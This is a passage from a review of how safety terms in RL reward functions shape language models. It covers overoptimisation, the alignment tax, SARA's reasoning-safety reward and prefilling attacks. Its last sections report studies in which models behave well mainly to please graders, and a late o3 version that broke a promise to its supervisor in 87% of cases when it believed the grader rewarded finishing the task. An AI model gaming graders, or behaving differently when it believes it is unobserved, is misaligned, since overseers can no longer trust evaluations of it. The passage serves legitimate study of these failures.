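| Written, word by word | −4.14 | 3.01 | 5.52 | 88% |
| **7 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Before PPO | −2.65 | 3.49 | 5.81 | 50% |
| Single number | −12.23 | 1.25 | 5.23 | 60% |
| Written, summed | −8.22 | 2.92 | 5.49 | 64% |
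| Written, word by word | −4.03 | 2.74 | 5.51 | 81% |

With the ordinary reward model, helpfulness collapsed and its spread shrank by about two thirds or more, as one would expect if most answers became the same refusal. Word-by-word feedback prevented most of this and also gave the safest answers. It also stopped summaries from growing, keeping them within 2% of their original length.

The summed version used the same corrections but still lost much of the helpfulness. Most of that benefit therefore seems to come from identifying which words were at fault, which fits Wu and colleagues' results with sentence-level toxicity rewards. An obvious weakness of the method is that it penalizes a good answer for any wording the reward model wouldn't have produced. The models were also small and are now old.

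### Clean, fluent and wrong

When a model rewrites a toxic comment, the result should say the same thing politely, but toxicity and fluency scores don't measure whether the meaning has stayed the same. For example, "Please feed the dog grapes" is a polite and grammatical rewrite of "Don't feed the dog grapes, you idiot," but it reverses the warning, and grapes can kill dogs.

Researchers therefore add a term for similarity to the original, as in *Text Detoxification*. The simplest kind counts shared words. The next table multiplies the share of the original's seven words that a rewrite keeps by an invented score for politeness:

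| Text | Politeness | Words kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't feed the dog grapes, you idiot. | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Please don't feed the dog grapes. | 0.99 | 71% | **0.71** |
| Please feed the dog grapes. | 0.99 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Grapes are poisonous to dogs, so keep them out of his bowl. | 0.99 | 14% | 0.14 |

The similarity term works as intended in the extreme cases. Copying the insult scores low, and so would a polite remark about the weather. But the dangerous rewrite scores four times as high as the accurate paraphrase in the last row, so training on a group of only those two would favour the dangerous one.

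Metrics that compare meanings, such as BERTScore, score paraphrases more fairly. They can still rate a sentence and its negation as similar, because the two share a subject and nearly all their words. A model trained to detect contradictions would be a better check for this error, but it would add another scorer that the policy might learn to exploit.

Work on private rewriting provides the best measurement of what a content term contributes. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for essential details, their medical rewrites kept less than half as much of the information the outside model needed. That reward checked for details that people would miss, so it was more specific than a measure of overall similarity.

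### When a higher score means worse text

A scorer stands in for readers' judgement. Raising its score usually improves the text at first, but past some point the text gets worse even as the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

When a reward has several terms, each has its own turning point, and these points depend on one another. Suppose readers dislike answers of more than 200 words, and the policy's answers start at 120. A safety term favours warnings of 30 words each, and a helpfulness term favours extra facts of 40 words each. Adding two warnings brings an answer to 180 words and adding two facts brings it to 200, so either change alone is acceptable, but both together bring it to 260. A developer who found the best setting for each term separately and then combined them would therefore get answers that are too long.

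*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this problem. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday dialogues, with one reward for overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Each reward had a turning point, beyond which a higher score meant worse dialogues, and the correlation between the two rewards shifted these points. The researchers used Lagrange multipliers to keep each score from passing its turning point, which improved the dialogues on a separate evaluation. Safe RLHF uses the same mathematics to limit harm, whereas here the multipliers limit the rewards themselves. Locating the turning points requires an independent measure of quality. The experiments also used GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models.

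The KL penalty is the more common protection against overoptimisation. It limits how far the policy can drift, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the penalty is weak, even a small bonus for stock warnings can train the policy to add one to most answers.

The measured benefit of the KL penalty varies. In Lu and colleagues' toxicity experiments, removing it from Quark raised perplexity only slightly. In the study of written feedback, the PPO runs that collapsed into refusals had a KL penalty throughout. A stronger penalty might have preserved more variety, but it would also have limited the intended change.

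### Reasoning ability after safety training

Researchers call the loss of other abilities an alignment tax or safety tax. Liu and colleagues averaged scores on four tests, one of mathematics, one of general knowledge and two of programming, before and after safety training:

| | Before | Supervised training | GRPO | GRPO with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
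| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.8 | 67.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.8 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 78.5 |

Reinforcement learning did less damage than supervised training on all three models. With plain GRPO, mathematics scores fell by at most one point, while general-knowledge scores fell by 3 to 9 points. The apparent gain for the 14-billion-parameter model in the last column is doubtful because it depends on a general-knowledge score of 74.40, which is also listed for the 4-billion-parameter model and may be a copying error. The average on the other three tests hardly changed.

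Other work finds almost no loss. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) trained two distilled DeepSeek models with SARA, which rewards safe reasoning as well as safe answers. On GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), the 8-billion-parameter model gained slightly less than a point. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 points on one and gained 0.4 on the other. Rewarding only safe answers did about as little harm, so the reward for reasoning doesn't explain the difference from Liu and colleagues' results.

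The training prompts may explain some of the change in general ability. Half of SARA's 2,000 prompts were harmless requests that models tend to refuse. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the harmless prompts lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 65.8 to 63.0. A policy that refuses test questions, or answers them warily, would lose points even if it could still answer them correctly. The measured change also depends on the test. The Qwen team's hybrid reward lowered its thinking model's score by almost five points on science questions but only one on programming.

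In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for post-training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and excessive agreement with the user. The best methods significantly reduced each fault and largely preserved general ability, even though each training run took only about 30 minutes on a single chip. The methods weren't limited to reward terms, and the agents looked for ones that preserved general ability, so a developer who adds a safety term without such a search may not get the same result.

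### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

A reasoning model can work out how to help with a harmful request and then refuse it. If the reward depends only on the answer, the refusal gets the same reward as one whose reasoning identified the danger from the start. Zhou and colleagues designed SARA to address this problem. They call a mismatch between reasoning and answer "deceptive safety alignment", although a mismatch doesn't by itself show an intention to deceive.

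The researchers tested five models on 313 harmful requests, looking for mismatches, where the reasoning was safe and the answer unsafe, or the reverse. Under normal conditions, 5.8% of outputs from Google's Gemma 4 8B were mismatched. The researchers then forced the model to begin its reasoning with text that went along with the request, an attack known as prefilling. Its answers were still safe 97.4% of the time, but its reasoning recognised the harm only 52.1% of the time, and mismatches rose to 37.4%. Under the same attack, only 1.6% of outputs from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were mismatched.

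For a harmful prompt, SARA's reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{reasoning}} \times \Big(1 - \frac{k}{N}\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

A guard model rates the safety of the reasoning and the answer from 0 to 1. $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number before the one in which the model first recognises the harm and turns away from it. If it never does, $k = N$. Suppose a safe refusal follows 20 sentences of reasoning with a safety rating of 0.9. The reward is 0.86 if the model recognises the harm and turns away in the fifth sentence, and 0.5 if it never does. For harmless prompts, the reward depends only on how fully the model helps.

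Zhou and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model under prefilling:

| Reward | Reasoning recognises harm | Safe answers | Reasoning and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 87.9% | 66.8% |
| Safety of the answer | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| Safety of the reasoning | 64.2% | 99.4% | 84.4% |
| Early recognition of harm | 71.6% | 93.3% | 81.5% |
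| SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |

Rewarding the answer made nearly all the answers safe but barely changed the reasoning. SARA improved the reasoning most, but its answers were slightly less safe. These measurements call for caution because the language model that looked for sentences recognising the harm also supplied part of SARA's reward, so the policy may have learned phrases that this model detects. The agreement measure also counts cases where the reasoning and the answer are both unsafe. Penalising the visible reasoning can make it less informative about how a model reached its answer.

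### Good conduct for the grader's sake

A model may also behave well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

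Good behaviour alone can't reveal the motive, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one act alike whenever the grader rewards honesty. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They made two copies and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and the company's leaders prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If $f$ is the style, the grader gap is

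$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the leaders prefer } f$$

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and a model that follows the leaders has a negative gap. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a particular party. The method identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

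They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and company leaders, stayed fairly flat.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the rates of broken promises:

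| | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would have looked like the more honest of the two in an evaluation that it expected to reward honesty. This is a problem for any safety term, because a reward-seeking policy can earn the full safety reward yet may behave differently when it believes nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues add that penalising misbehaviour may only change the model's beliefs about what graders want.

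It isn't clear how general the trend is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and didn't find the effect. The o3 results come from a single training run, so the outcome may depend on the tasks, the graders or the amount of training.

The remedy for an unwanted trait depends on why it is spreading. For example, if a scorer overrates warnings, correcting the scorer should help, but if warnings merely accompany safe answers, the policy needs more examples of safe answers without them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common.
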